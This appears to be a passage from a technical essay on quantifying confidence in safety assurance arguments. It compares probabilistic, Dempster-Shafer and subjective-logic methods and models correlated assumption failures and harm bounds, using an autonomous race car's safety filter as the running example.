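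The probability that all three subclaims are true cannot exceed 0.8, the smallest of the three confidences. The last four results in the table are all higher than 0.8, so they can't be right when every subclaim has to hold, although they can be right for the situations they are meant for.

The car's safety proof uses all five assumptions, so every one of them has to hold. Excellent evidence about the tyres cannot make up for a value function with the wrong sign. The car is therefore a cumulative case, and Bloomfield and Rushby still accept multiplying the probabilities or adding the doubts in such cases. Their complaint that the results are low has little force here, because each additional required assumption is another way to lose the guarantee.

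Their treatment of sideclaims can be too pessimistic. In the example of the unreachable code, they give 90% confidence to the sideclaim that testing and analysis are diverse enough, and multiply $0.995 \times 0.9$ to get just under 0.90. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so adding a second method appears to have reduced confidence. The multiplication treats the main claim as false whenever the sideclaim is false. But even if the two methods share blind spots, the tests still support the main claim at 95%. Allowing for this gives $0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 \approx 0.99$.

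### Multiplying doubts by mistake

The car's guarantee no longer holds if any one of its five assumptions fails. If the assumptions are independent, the chance of that is about 0.11. Multiplying the five doubts together instead gives 0.0000000015, which is the chance that all five assumptions fail at once, so it does not justify 99.99999985% confidence in the guarantee.

The mistake is even easier to see with weak assumptions. Suppose an assessor is only 60% confident in each of five independent assumptions. Multiplying the doubts and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$, but the probability that all five hold is $0.6^5$, or about 0.08. Adding another weak assumption raises the first number and lowers the second.

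Multiplying doubts is right when separate lines of evidence support a single assumption, such as a bench test and a track test that both support the claim that the steering motor reaches its modelled speed. Even then, the result depends on whether the lines of evidence are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that two subclaims with 49% confidence each give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but anything from 49% to 98% if they are not. If both tests relied on the same faulty angle sensor, the second would add very little.

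### Giving ignorance its own number

A confidence of 0.5 can mean that an assessor has good evidence of even odds, or no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by dividing belief into three parts that add up to 1: belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and a remainder committed to neither.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reworks an example in which the theory combines two pieces of evidence about the claim that a hazard is rare enough. An analysis of possible faults gives 0.7 for, 0.1 against and 0.2 undecided, and testing gives 0.5 for, 0.2 against and 0.3 undecided. The theory's standard rule has three steps.

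1. Multiply each part of the first opinion by each part of the second.
2. Sort the products. Those that favour the claim add up to 0.66, those against it to 0.09, and the undecided one is 0.06. The remaining 0.19 comes from pairs in which one source is for the claim and the other against it.
3. Discard the contradictory 0.19 and divide the rest by 0.81 so that they add up to 1 again.

The result is 0.815 for, 0.111 against and 0.074 undecided. Belief in the claim is higher than from either source alone, which is reasonable if the sources are independent. This rule is unsuitable for combining the car's five assumptions, because it treats its inputs as evidence about the same claim.

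Subjective logic, a related method, has separate rules for evidence about one claim and for several claims that must all be true. It also adds a base rate, the probability an assessor would give the claim without any evidence. To turn an opinion into a single probability, the assessor adds the belief to the base rate times the uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, carried such opinions through a small safety argument from the evidence to the top. Its main claim requires two subclaims, for which they had reached these opinions:

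| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subclaim | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Second subclaim | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If both base rates are one half, the belief that both subclaims are true is

$$b = b_1 b_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(b_1 u_2 + u_1 b_2) = 0.697 + 0.078 = 0.775,$$

where $b$ stands for belief and $u$ for uncertainty. The disbelief is $d_1 + d_2 - d_1 d_2 = 0.05$, and the remaining 0.175 is uncertainty. Herd and colleagues then allow for doubt about the reasoning step itself. They give a belief of 0.95 to the main claim if both subclaims are true, and full disbelief if not. The final opinion is 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

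The rule for required claims assumes independence, just as the ordinary product does. Converted to single probabilities, the two subclaims are 0.91 and 0.90, and their product is 0.819. The combined opinion before the last step has a base rate of one quarter, so its probability is $0.775 + 0.25 \times 0.175$, which is also 0.819. The extra number measures how much evidence there is, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions fail together. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence often violates the independence their rules require, for instance when several measurements come from the same dataset.

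The method can also turn counts into opinions. With $r$ successes and no failures, the belief is $r/(r+2)$ and the uncertainty is $2/(r+2)$, so 300 clean sessions give a belief of 0.993 and an uncertainty of 0.007. This opinion is about a single session. With the same record and uniform prior, the probability that the next 100 sessions are all clean is only 75%, so an assessor who used 0.993 in a calculation about the whole deployment would badly understate the doubt.

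Bloomfield and Rushby reject both methods for the inner steps of a safety case. In their view, anyone using them is trying to judge three things at once: whether the argument is logically sound, whether any counter-evidence defeats it, and how strong it is. They also take the many competing combination rules as a sign that the theory is unsettled.

Others prefer to avoid numbers. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mark each basic claim as true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true only if the evidence points clearly one way, has an uncontroversial interpretation, and comes from a trusted source and a recognised method. A claim with weaker evidence can still be used as an assumption, provided someone can enforce it or detect when it fails. Any claim still marked uncertain generally makes the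 main conclusion uncertain too, and Hafver and colleagues argue that nobody should then accept the argument. They share the worry about false precision.

This is a good way to find assumptions that need more work. For the car, the missing variables for tyre wear and overheating would probably leave the specification uncertain, and the team would have to deal with them. But the method doesn't show whether the remaining doubt is 5% or 50%, which anyone weighing the risk of a test programme against its benefits needs to know.

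### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, reviewed twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it, five used Bayesian networks, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the methods gave an implausible result in at least one case. They found no such case for the other three, but two of those had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable.

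Some methods let strong evidence hide a serious gap. In one example, an averaging rule gives a belief of 0.801 that engineers have dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the proof for one hazard was worthless because someone had entered its premises incorrectly. Belief that this hazard had been dealt with fell from 0.8 to 0.05, but the overall figure fell only to 0.765. If safety requires dealing with all 21 hazards, then under the Fréchet bounds the overall figure can't be higher than the lowest figure for any single hazard, which here is 0.05.

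The same averaging rule is sensitive to how engineers divide up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that belief dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. The 0.079 seems to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain, and dividing by three gives 0.555. The objection still holds, since regrouping hazards should not change confidence by 20 percentage points.

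The same effect appears in the car example. A plain average of the five confidences is 0.977, which is above the Fréchet upper bound of 0.95. If the team splits the specification assumption into three, with doubts of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, the average rises to 0.984, although nothing about the car has changed and the doubts still sum to 0.115.

In one method based on Bayesian networks, a crucial input barely affected the result. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

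They also criticise a method that multiplies beliefs, because small doubts about each of 20 hazards turn into a large doubt about the whole system. This criticism is weaker, because if safety requires 20 independent claims and each has a doubt of 5%, the chance that at least one is false really is 64%. They are right, however, that a low total can come from many small doubts or from clear evidence of one uncontrolled hazard, and a reader cannot tell which from the total alone. An assessor should therefore report the separate doubts alongside the total.

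### How far Bloomfield and Rushby's reply succeeds

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method is immune to these examples, and they repeat the claim in a revision from March 2026. Their main defence is that reviewers calculate confidence only for an argument that has already passed review. The reviewers first look for defeaters and judge whether each subclaim is true and each step is valid. An argument with a worthless proof or a hopeless list of hazards would fail, so nobody would calculate a number for it.

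This answers the extreme cases. Their formula also behaves sensibly in the example of the incomplete hazard list, because it multiplies by the confidence in completeness. With 90% confidence that the listed hazards are under control, it gives 89.9% if completeness has 99.9% confidence and 76.5% if it has 85%. At 0.1% it would give 0.09%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote this last input as 0.01%, but it makes no difference to the argument.)

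The defence is less convincing for subclaims that only just pass the review. Suppose reviewers accept 20 required subclaims, 19 with 99% confidence and one with 70%. The equally weighted average is 97.6%, but the probability that all 20 are true is at most 70%. The average hides the weak subclaim, although Bloomfield and Rushby say the calculation will reveal weak subclaims. They do suggest the product and the sum of doubts as extra checks for this purpose.

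One of their examples has this weakness. They argue that a program is correct because it passed its tests (97% confidence), its specification is right (99%) and the procedure for judging the test results is right (92%). They average the three and get 96%. But the argument needs all three to be true, and the probability of that is between 88% and 92%. The program might still be correct if the judging procedure is wrong, but nothing in the argument supports the extra confidence. They say that the average ignores how these subclaims depend on one another, and go on to analyse the example with a Bayesian network.

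They also dismiss the objection about dividing up hazards as contrived. In the example they discuss, two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, and splitting the first into ten raises the average to 90.9%. They reply that engineers divide hazards naturally and that confidence in each part would change to match. Their own weighted formula provides a better answer. If the ten new parts share the original subclaim's weight, the result stays at 72.5%, so the problem arises only when all subclaims are weighted equally.

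Graydon and Holloway's broader objection is that hardly anyone has tested whether such calculations give trustworthy results when ordinary safety analysts use them. The best evidence they found was an experiment in which 31 master's students rated simple arguments. The students' ratings differed from the formula's by about one step on the rating scale, and from their own earlier ratings by nearly as much. The experimenters had also used the same data to tune the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby don't answer this objection, because they offer worked examples but no experiment.

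The Fréchet bounds are theorems, so they don't need experimental testing, but inaccurate doubts will still give an inaccurate total. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar answers. The car's operator could ask two teams to estimate the five doubts separately. If one team's total is 0.115 and the other's is 0.4, the teams should compare their doubts one by one before anyone relies on either total.

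## How errors in the assumptions correlate

The Fréchet bounds hold for any dependence between the assumptions, so they cannot show how strong it is. Most dependence comes from common causes, which are single conditions or mistakes that make several assumptions fail together. An assessor who identifies these causes can replace the range between the bounds with an estimate, and the team can often remove the causes.

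### Where common causes come from

Some common causes are physical, such as a damp track, which gives the tyres less grip than the vehicle model assumes ($A_1$). Matching the car's motion then requires a larger disturbance in the equations, which can exceed the disturbance bound ($A_2$). If the car slides, its sideways speed is also harder to estimate ($A_3$). The written scope excludes wet pavement, but dew on a shaded stretch can go unnoticed.

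Errors can also correlate because the estimates share evidence. Suppose a team estimates both the disturbance bound and the position error from the same 300 sessions. The doubts are 0.01 and 0.005 if those sessions represent the deployment well, and 0.21 and 0.055 if they don't. With a 10% chance that the sessions are unrepresentative, the overall doubts come to 0.03 and 0.01, as in the worked example. But the chance that at least one of the two assumptions fails is about 1.5% if the sessions are representative and 25% if they aren't, and the team can't find out which is true by running more sessions of the same kind. If several estimates come from one simulator, its errors link them in the same way.

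People also carry a misunderstanding from one task to the next. Suppose an engineer thinks the corridor ends at the outer edge of the painted line when it ends at the inner edge. If that engineer writes both the specification and the tests, both will contain the mistake and the filter will pass. Someone else could find the mistake in minutes with a tape measure.

The filter also makes errors in the assumptions correlate, because it intervenes mostly near the limit of what the car can do, where engineers have the least data. Suppose the residual exceeds its bound in 1 of every 1,000 time steps, and the filter intervenes in 2% of time steps. If the residual exceeds its bound only during interventions, it does so in $0.001/0.02$, or 5%, of those time steps. Hard steering may also make the state estimate worse at the same moments, and an average over the whole session would not show either effect.

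### A damp track

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the track is damp and nobody notices. On a damp track, the grip assumption fails with probability 0.4 and the state-estimate assumption with probability 0.3. On a dry track, each fails with probability 0.005. These figures are invented for a single session, and I made them far higher than those in the earlier table so that the effect is easy to see.

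The simplest way to handle a common cause is to condition on it. The assessor works out each probability separately for a damp track and a dry one, then averages the results, weighted by the chances of damp and dry. The results below assume that the two assumptions fail independently once the state of the track is known.

| Outcome | Calculation | Result | If fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
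| Both hold | $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.95 \times 0.995^2$ | 0.9615 | 0.9560 |
| Both fail | $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.005^2$ | 0.0060 | 0.0005 |

The last column is the product of the overall probabilities, with the grip assumption failing about 2.5% of the time and the state estimate about 2%. The common cause adds 0.0055, the covariance of the two failures, to both rows. This hardly changes 0.9560 but makes 0.0005 twelve times as large. Positive correlation therefore makes a guarantee that needs both assumptions slightly more likely to hold, but makes a backup arrangement that needs only one much more likely to fail.

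The calculation also shows how much an inspection helps. If someone checks the surface before each session, catches nine damp tracks in ten and cancels those sessions, the chance of driving on a damp track falls to about 0.5%. The chance that both assumptions fail falls from 0.0060 to 0.0007, and the chance that at least one fails from 0.038 to 0.013.

But "damp" may be too coarse a category. Suppose half the damp tracks are soaked, with failure probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the other half are barely moist and cause no failures. The averages for damp tracks are still 0.4 and 0.3, but the chance that both assumptions fail on a damp track is 0.24 instead of 0.12. An assessor who conditions on a cause should therefore check whether failures still tend to coincide within each category.

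### Adding a second safeguard

Suppose someone beside the track can cut the car's power and apply its brakes by radio. The chance that this backup fails to stop the car before it hits a barrier is 0.05, and the doubt in the filter's guarantee is 0.115, the sum from the worked example. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is $0.115 \times 0.05$, or about 0.006. If the backup fails only when the guarantee has also failed, the chance of both is 0.05. The backup would then fail in 43% of the cases where the guarantee fails, compared with 5% under independence.

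A damp track could cause some of this overlap, because it also lengthens the braking distance. Even a rare common cause matters. If the safeguards are otherwise independent, a 1% chance of a condition that defeats both raises the chance that both fail from 0.006 to 0.014.

The effect of correlation grows with the number of safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1. If the protections fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they always fail together, it is still 0.1. Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded that the techniques could fail under many of the same conditions.

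### Programs written separately

Engineers often hope that people who work separately will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students did not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

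Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

In some pairs, one program failed on every input where the other did. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from the other university, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared 0.3 failures on average. Program 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs but would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Program 19 shared only one failure with program 8. A program's overall reliability is therefore a poor guide to its value as a backup.

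About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They point out that the result comes from one small program and does not show that backup programs are useless.

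The programmers did not need to copy each other for their errors to coincide, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives a formula from Littlewood and Miller for the chance that two programs both fail on a random input:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P_A P_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the programs' overall failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ measure how difficult each input is for the two ways of developing the program. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and defeat any given program with probability 0.1, while the rest never cause a failure. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on $0.01 \times 0.1^2$ of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate under independence.

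Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. There were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the overlap. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form a long, flat triangle.

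Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But 10,296 of those trios contain at least two programs that never failed on their own, so the vote could not go wrong. Of the other 7,000 trios, 1,548 never failed. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but not the ones that two members shared.

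### Models with a common-cause term

The beta-factor model summarises dependence in one number, $\beta$, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. It assumes that the common cause defeats every component in the group. For two components that each fail with probability $q$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + (1-\beta)^2 q^2.$$

For the two positioning systems with a doubt of 0.05 each, $\beta = 0.1$ gives a probability of $0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007$ that both fail, nearly three times the 0.0025 under independence. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* leaves out the second term because two independent failures at once are usually rare.

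The binomial failure rate model is less drastic. It treats the common cause as a shock that each component may or may not survive. The damp track is a shock of this kind, since each assumption still has a good chance of holding when the track is damp. Kelly and Hemphill compared several methods of estimating common-cause failures, using simulated data as sparse as real plant data. The beta-factor method gave cautious estimates. The binomial method did best when joint failures were extremely rare, but it could underestimate them if the failures did not fit its model.

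Rushby describes a backup that avoids the problem of hard inputs. The main system is complex and fails on a demand with probability $P_A$. The backup is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it would never fail, and $P_B$ is the probability that it isn't perfect. Whether the backup is perfect is the same for every demand, so a hard demand cannot make it imperfect. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are known, the chance that both systems fail on a demand is at most $P_A P_B$, even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.

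An assessor's beliefs about the two numbers may still be linked, for instance because both systems rely on the same requirements. Rushby puts all such links into a common-cause probability $C$ and gets

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx C + P_A P_B.$$

With $C = 10^{-5}$ and $P_A = P_B = 10^{-3}$, the result is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, of which $C$ contributes more than 90%. Further work on either system would hardly reduce it, so the team would do better to check the shared requirements.

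### Copulas

A copula joins separately estimated probabilities into a joint distribution without changing any of them. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest copulas for modelling dependence between verification assumptions, which their method treats as conditionally independent.

The Gaussian copula gives each safeguard a hidden score that follows a bell curve. A safeguard fails when its score falls below a threshold, set so that the failure probability equals the assessor's doubt. The correlation between the scores determines how often the safeguards fail together. For the filter and the radio cut-off, with doubts of 0.115 and 0.05, the copula gives these results.

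| Correlation of the hidden scores | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 |
| 0.75 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.050 |

A moderate correlation of 0.5 more than triples the chance of a joint failure. But nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the correlation is hard to justify with evidence. The Gaussian copula also makes very extreme scores almost independent unless the correlation is perfect, so it can understate the risk from a rare and severe cause, such as a sudden downpour, that defeats both safeguards. If an assessor can name the cause, conditioning on it is easier to check than a correlation between hidden scores.

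### Testing with a fallible oracle

A Bayesian network extends conditioning to several linked causes. It is a diagram of claims connected by arrows, and each claim has a table of its probabilities given the claims that point to it. The damp track example is a very small network, with one cause and two effects.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to model a program that has passed its tests, the same example in which a plain average of the subclaims gave 96%. A test oracle decides whether each test result is right. The program and the oracle both come from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong.

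| | Specification correct (99%) | Specification incorrect (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 99% | 50% |
| Oracle is correct | 95% | 2% |

A correct program always passes if the oracle is correct, and passes half the time if the oracle is incorrect. An incorrect program passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% with an incorrect one.

From these tables, the oracle is wrong about 6% of the time overall but 36% of the time when the program is wrong, because a bad specification is often to blame for both. The chance that an incorrect program passes is therefore

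$$0.64 \times 0.05 + 0.36 \times 0.30 \approx 0.14.$$

Before testing, the probability that the program is incorrect is 1.5%. Passing the tests reduces it to 0.22%. If the test oracle's errors were independent of the program's, an incorrect program would pass with a probability of only 0.065, so an assessor who assumed independence would arrive at 0.10% instead.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program passes 33% of the time instead of 14%. The 33% figure matches the tables only if an incorrect oracle passes an incorrect program about 83% of the time, not 30%, so either the printed table or the calculation contains an error. In both cases, their conclusion that the poor oracle makes the tests weak evidence still holds.

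They then add a rating of how testable the specification is. A correct specification gets a high rating 95% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. When the specification is correct and rated high, the oracle is correct 99% of the time. If the team requires a high rating before testing starts, the chance that an incorrect program passes falls to 7.6% by the printed table, or to 13% by Bloomfield and Rushby's own calculation. The requirement helps because it screens out bad specifications and improves the oracle.

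Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they chose the input numbers arbitrarily. They value the network mainly for asking "what if" questions and for making assessors think about which claims depend on each other. Nobody can generate the network automatically from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't record those dependencies.

### When a second argument adds little

Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for an argument in which every claim was required and independent, and suggested that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give better results. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined how much a second argument adds. They considered two arguments for the claim that a program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. One relies on thousands of tests without a failure, and the other on a successful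 mathematical verification of the program against its specification.

The tests depend on a correct oracle and the verification on a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumptions that an incorrect oracle reports every test as passed and that any program passes verification against an incorrect specification. They describe an expert's beliefs with a Bayesian network and calculate how much doubt remains after the program passes both the tests and the verification.

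In a favourable example, each argument alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. Combining them helps, but multiplying the doubts would have given 0.014, about a third of the correct figure. In another example, the oracle and the specification are each 80% likely to be correct, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 instead of the 0.04 expected under independence. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and the two together leave 0.062, so verification adds little to the tests.

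The remaining doubt can depend heavily on whether the oracle is wrong in the same cases as the specification. Littlewood and Wright take a case where the specification is wrong with probability 0.2 and verification is otherwise infallible. The doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong, but about 450 times as large, at 0.098, if the oracle is always wrong when the specification is.

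A second argument can even lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright found an example with the following results.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful verification | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

Each argument raises confidence on its own, but adding verification to the tests increases the doubt from 0.0004 to 0.033. The expert expects only about 1% of such programs to be perfect, and thinks that verification against a correct specification almost never passes an imperfect program. A successful verification is therefore surprising if the specification is correct but certain if it is wrong, so it raises the expert's doubt about the specification from 0.0004 to 0.037. In this example a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean test results lose their value as well.

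Littlewood and Wright don't know whether real experts hold beliefs like these, and they acknowledge that some of the values look unrealistic. Their worst-case assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. They also found no example of the reverse, in which tests lower the confidence that a verification has produced. Still, the example suggests that if a proof about the car's value function succeeds when everyone expected it to fail, the team should check the proof's assumptions before becoming more confident.

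### Estimating dependence when joint failures are rare

A record with no joint failures is weak evidence that the assumptions fail independently. In the damp-track example, both assumptions fail in 0.6% of sessions, so a team would have about a 16% chance of seeing no joint failure in 300 sessions. Independence becomes harder to test as systems become more reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for extremely reliable software, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

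Creating the common cause is often easier than waiting for it. The team could wet the track and run 50 sessions with plenty of empty space beyond the corridor. With the example's probabilities, it should expect the grip assumption to fail in about 20 sessions, the state estimate in 15, and both in 6. Ordinary testing would need about 1,000 sessions to produce 6 joint failures. The team then multiplies the joint failure rate on a damp track by the chance of an unnoticed damp track, which it can estimate from weather records and surface checks. If both assumptions fail in 12 of the 50 sessions instead of 6, something that varies among damp sessions, such as the depth of the water, is probably contributing to both failures.

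Near misses provide more data than failures. For each session, the team can record the largest residual and the largest position error, and check whether they tend to be high together. Three hundred sessions are enough to estimate that correlation reasonably well, even if neither quantity ever exceeded its limit. But the condition that would cause a joint failure may not appear in ordinary sessions, so a low correlation does not rule out a joint failure.

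Industries with long records can use failure data from similar equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the database that US regulators use for nuclear plants. Its alpha factors give the share of failure events in which exactly two components fail, exactly three fail, and so on. For one type of failure in pairs of motor-driven pumps, both pumps fail in 1.1% of all failure events, but in 3.5% of those with an environmental cause such as heat or debris. An assessor who knows the likely cause can therefore improve on the overall average.

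Even this database has few recent events, with 164 common-cause events recorded in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues combine the recent events with a prior based on older and broader data, and the estimate depends more on the prior when there are fewer events. They also found that the prior for strainers, which filter debris from water, is two to three times the general prior, while the prior for pumps is 40–70% lower than the general one. Estimates that use figures from the wrong kind of equipment can therefore be very inaccurate.

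A team without such records can calculate the result for several degrees of dependence and see whether its decision changes. If the operator would accept a 5% chance that both the filter's guarantee and the radio cut-off fail, the team doesn't need to estimate the dependence between them. If the operator would accept only 1%, a correlation of 0.25 in the copula already makes the risk too high, and the team needs evidence about what could make both fail.

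## From a failed assumption to the chance of harm

The doubts in the worked example measure how likely it is that the proof doesn't apply to the car. An operator deciding whether to run the car needs to know the chance of injury or damage instead. That chance is usually smaller, because a car can violate an assumption and still finish every session safely.

### The harm formula

Let $H$ be the event that some harm on the operator's list happens during the 100 sessions. The proof rules out $H$ if all five assumptions hold, so whenever $H$ happens, at least one assumption has failed. Every case of harm therefore belongs to at least one of the five events "$H$ happens and $A_i$ fails". Adding up the probabilities of these events gives a limit:

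$$P(H) \;\le\; \sum_i P(H \text{ and not } A_i) \;=\; \sum_i d_i h_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the doubt in assumption $A_i$, and $h_i = P(H \mid \text{not } A_i)$ is the chance of harm if that assumption fails. *Safe AI* (2022) uses a similar quantity for a perception unit, the probability that the whole system is unsafe given that the unit violates its specification.

The table applies the formula to the car. The harm chances are invented, like the doubts.

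| Assumption | Doubt | Chance of harm if it fails | Product | Share of total doubt | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$, model class | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.0080 | 17% | 25% |
| $A_2$, disturbance bound | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.0090 | 26% | 28% |
| $A_3$, state estimate | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 9% | 15% |
| $A_4$, numerics | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 4% | 2% |
| $A_5$, specification | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 43% | 31% |
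| Sum | 0.115 | | 0.0325 | | |

The chance of harm is at most 0.0325, less than a third of the total doubt. The specification no longer contributes much more than the disturbance bound. Removing one percentage point of doubt about the state estimate lowers the harm figure by 0.005, compared with 0.002 for the specification, so the state estimate is the better place to start if both take the same effort. Running more simulated sessions to check the numerics would hardly help, since even complete certainty about them would lower the figure by only 0.0005.

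The team can also lower the chance that a failed assumption leads to harm. Suppose a wider clear strip around the corridor halves that chance for each of the first four assumptions. The total falls to about 0.021, slightly lower than if the team had removed all doubt about the specification.

The multiplier for the completeness assumption $A_6$ should be 1, because its doubt of 0.05 is already a chance of harm. Including $A_6$ raises the total from 0.0325 to 0.0825, and gaps in the lists then account for 61% of the risk.

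### What the harm chances have to include

Each $h_i$ covers the whole deployment, so its size depends on how long the assumption stays false. A wrong vehicle model is wrong in all 100 sessions. If it causes harm in 1 session in 200, the chance of harm over the deployment is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 0.4. A breach of the disturbance bound usually affects a single session, so the 0.3 in the table means that nearly a third of such sessions end in harm. Per session, a breach is therefore far more dangerous than a wrong vehicle model.

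Each $h_i$ must also allow for other assumptions failing too. Engineers can easily miss this if they estimate $h_i$ by breaking one assumption in a simulator where everything else works. In the damp-track example, the grip assumption fails in about 2.5% of sessions, the state estimate in 2%, and both in 0.6%. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 if only one fails and 0.9 if both do. The true chance of harm per session is 0.0087. Using 0.1 for both assumptions gives 0.0045, about half the true value. The correct values of $h_i$ are 0.29 for grip and 0.34 for the state estimate, and they give an upper limit of 0.014.

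The chance of harm also depends on how much the system relies on its filter. When a professional driver tried to leave the corridor, Sahin and colleagues' filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time, so any error in the filter had many opportunities to cause a departure. It would have few with a cautious driver who stays near the centreline, so a chance of harm measured with one kind of driver doesn't apply to another.

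### Giving the filter the wrong grip

Sahin and colleagues' filter has a setting for the friction coefficient, which is the largest force a tyre can supply divided by the load on it. They estimate it at 0.92 for the real skidpad. In simulation, they varied the true and assumed friction separately, each from 0.52 to 1.32, and ran 30 trials of each of the 81 combinations. They tuned the racing controller badly so that the car would leave the corridor without the filter.

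| True friction | Assumed friction | Trials that left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 1.32 | correct, or wrong by up to about 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 (0.20 too low) | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 (0.20 too high) | 43% |
| 0.92 | 0.30 too low or too high | about 90% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 (0.20 too low) | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 (0.20 too high) | 73% |

Thirty clean trials of one combination would be weak evidence, because a filter that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of producing them. But 25 of the combinations have errors of no more than 0.10, for a total of 750 clean trials.

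The chance of leaving the corridor depends on the size of the error and rises steeply beyond a threshold. A single chance of harm for "the friction is wrong" therefore has to average over the possible sizes. Suppose that, if the friction figure is wrong, the error is about 0.10 with probability 0.7, 0.20 with probability 0.2 and 0.30 with probability 0.1. At a true friction of 0.92, the chance of a departure in one trial is about $0.2 \times 0.42 + 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 0.17. Over 100 sessions with the same error, a departure is almost certain if the error is 0.20 or more and unlikely otherwise, so the chance of at least one departure is about 0.3. If the operator stops after the first departure, and one departure in four hits something, the chance of harm is about 0.075.

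The direction of the error matters most on slippery surfaces. At a true friction of 0.72, assuming too much grip was more than four times as dangerous as assuming too little. An unnoticed damp patch produces the more dangerous error, because the filter still uses the friction value for a dry road.

Givens and colleagues found a similar threshold in their aircraft problem and showed that a designer can move it by changing the network's safety margin. They trained versions of their network with different margins and tested them with a faster pursuer and a slower evader than the filter assumed. Each version's collision rate held steady until the mismatch was roughly as large as its margin, and then rose. The version without a margin got worse almost as fast as DeepReach. With a larger margin, the region the network marks as safe matches the true safe region less well.

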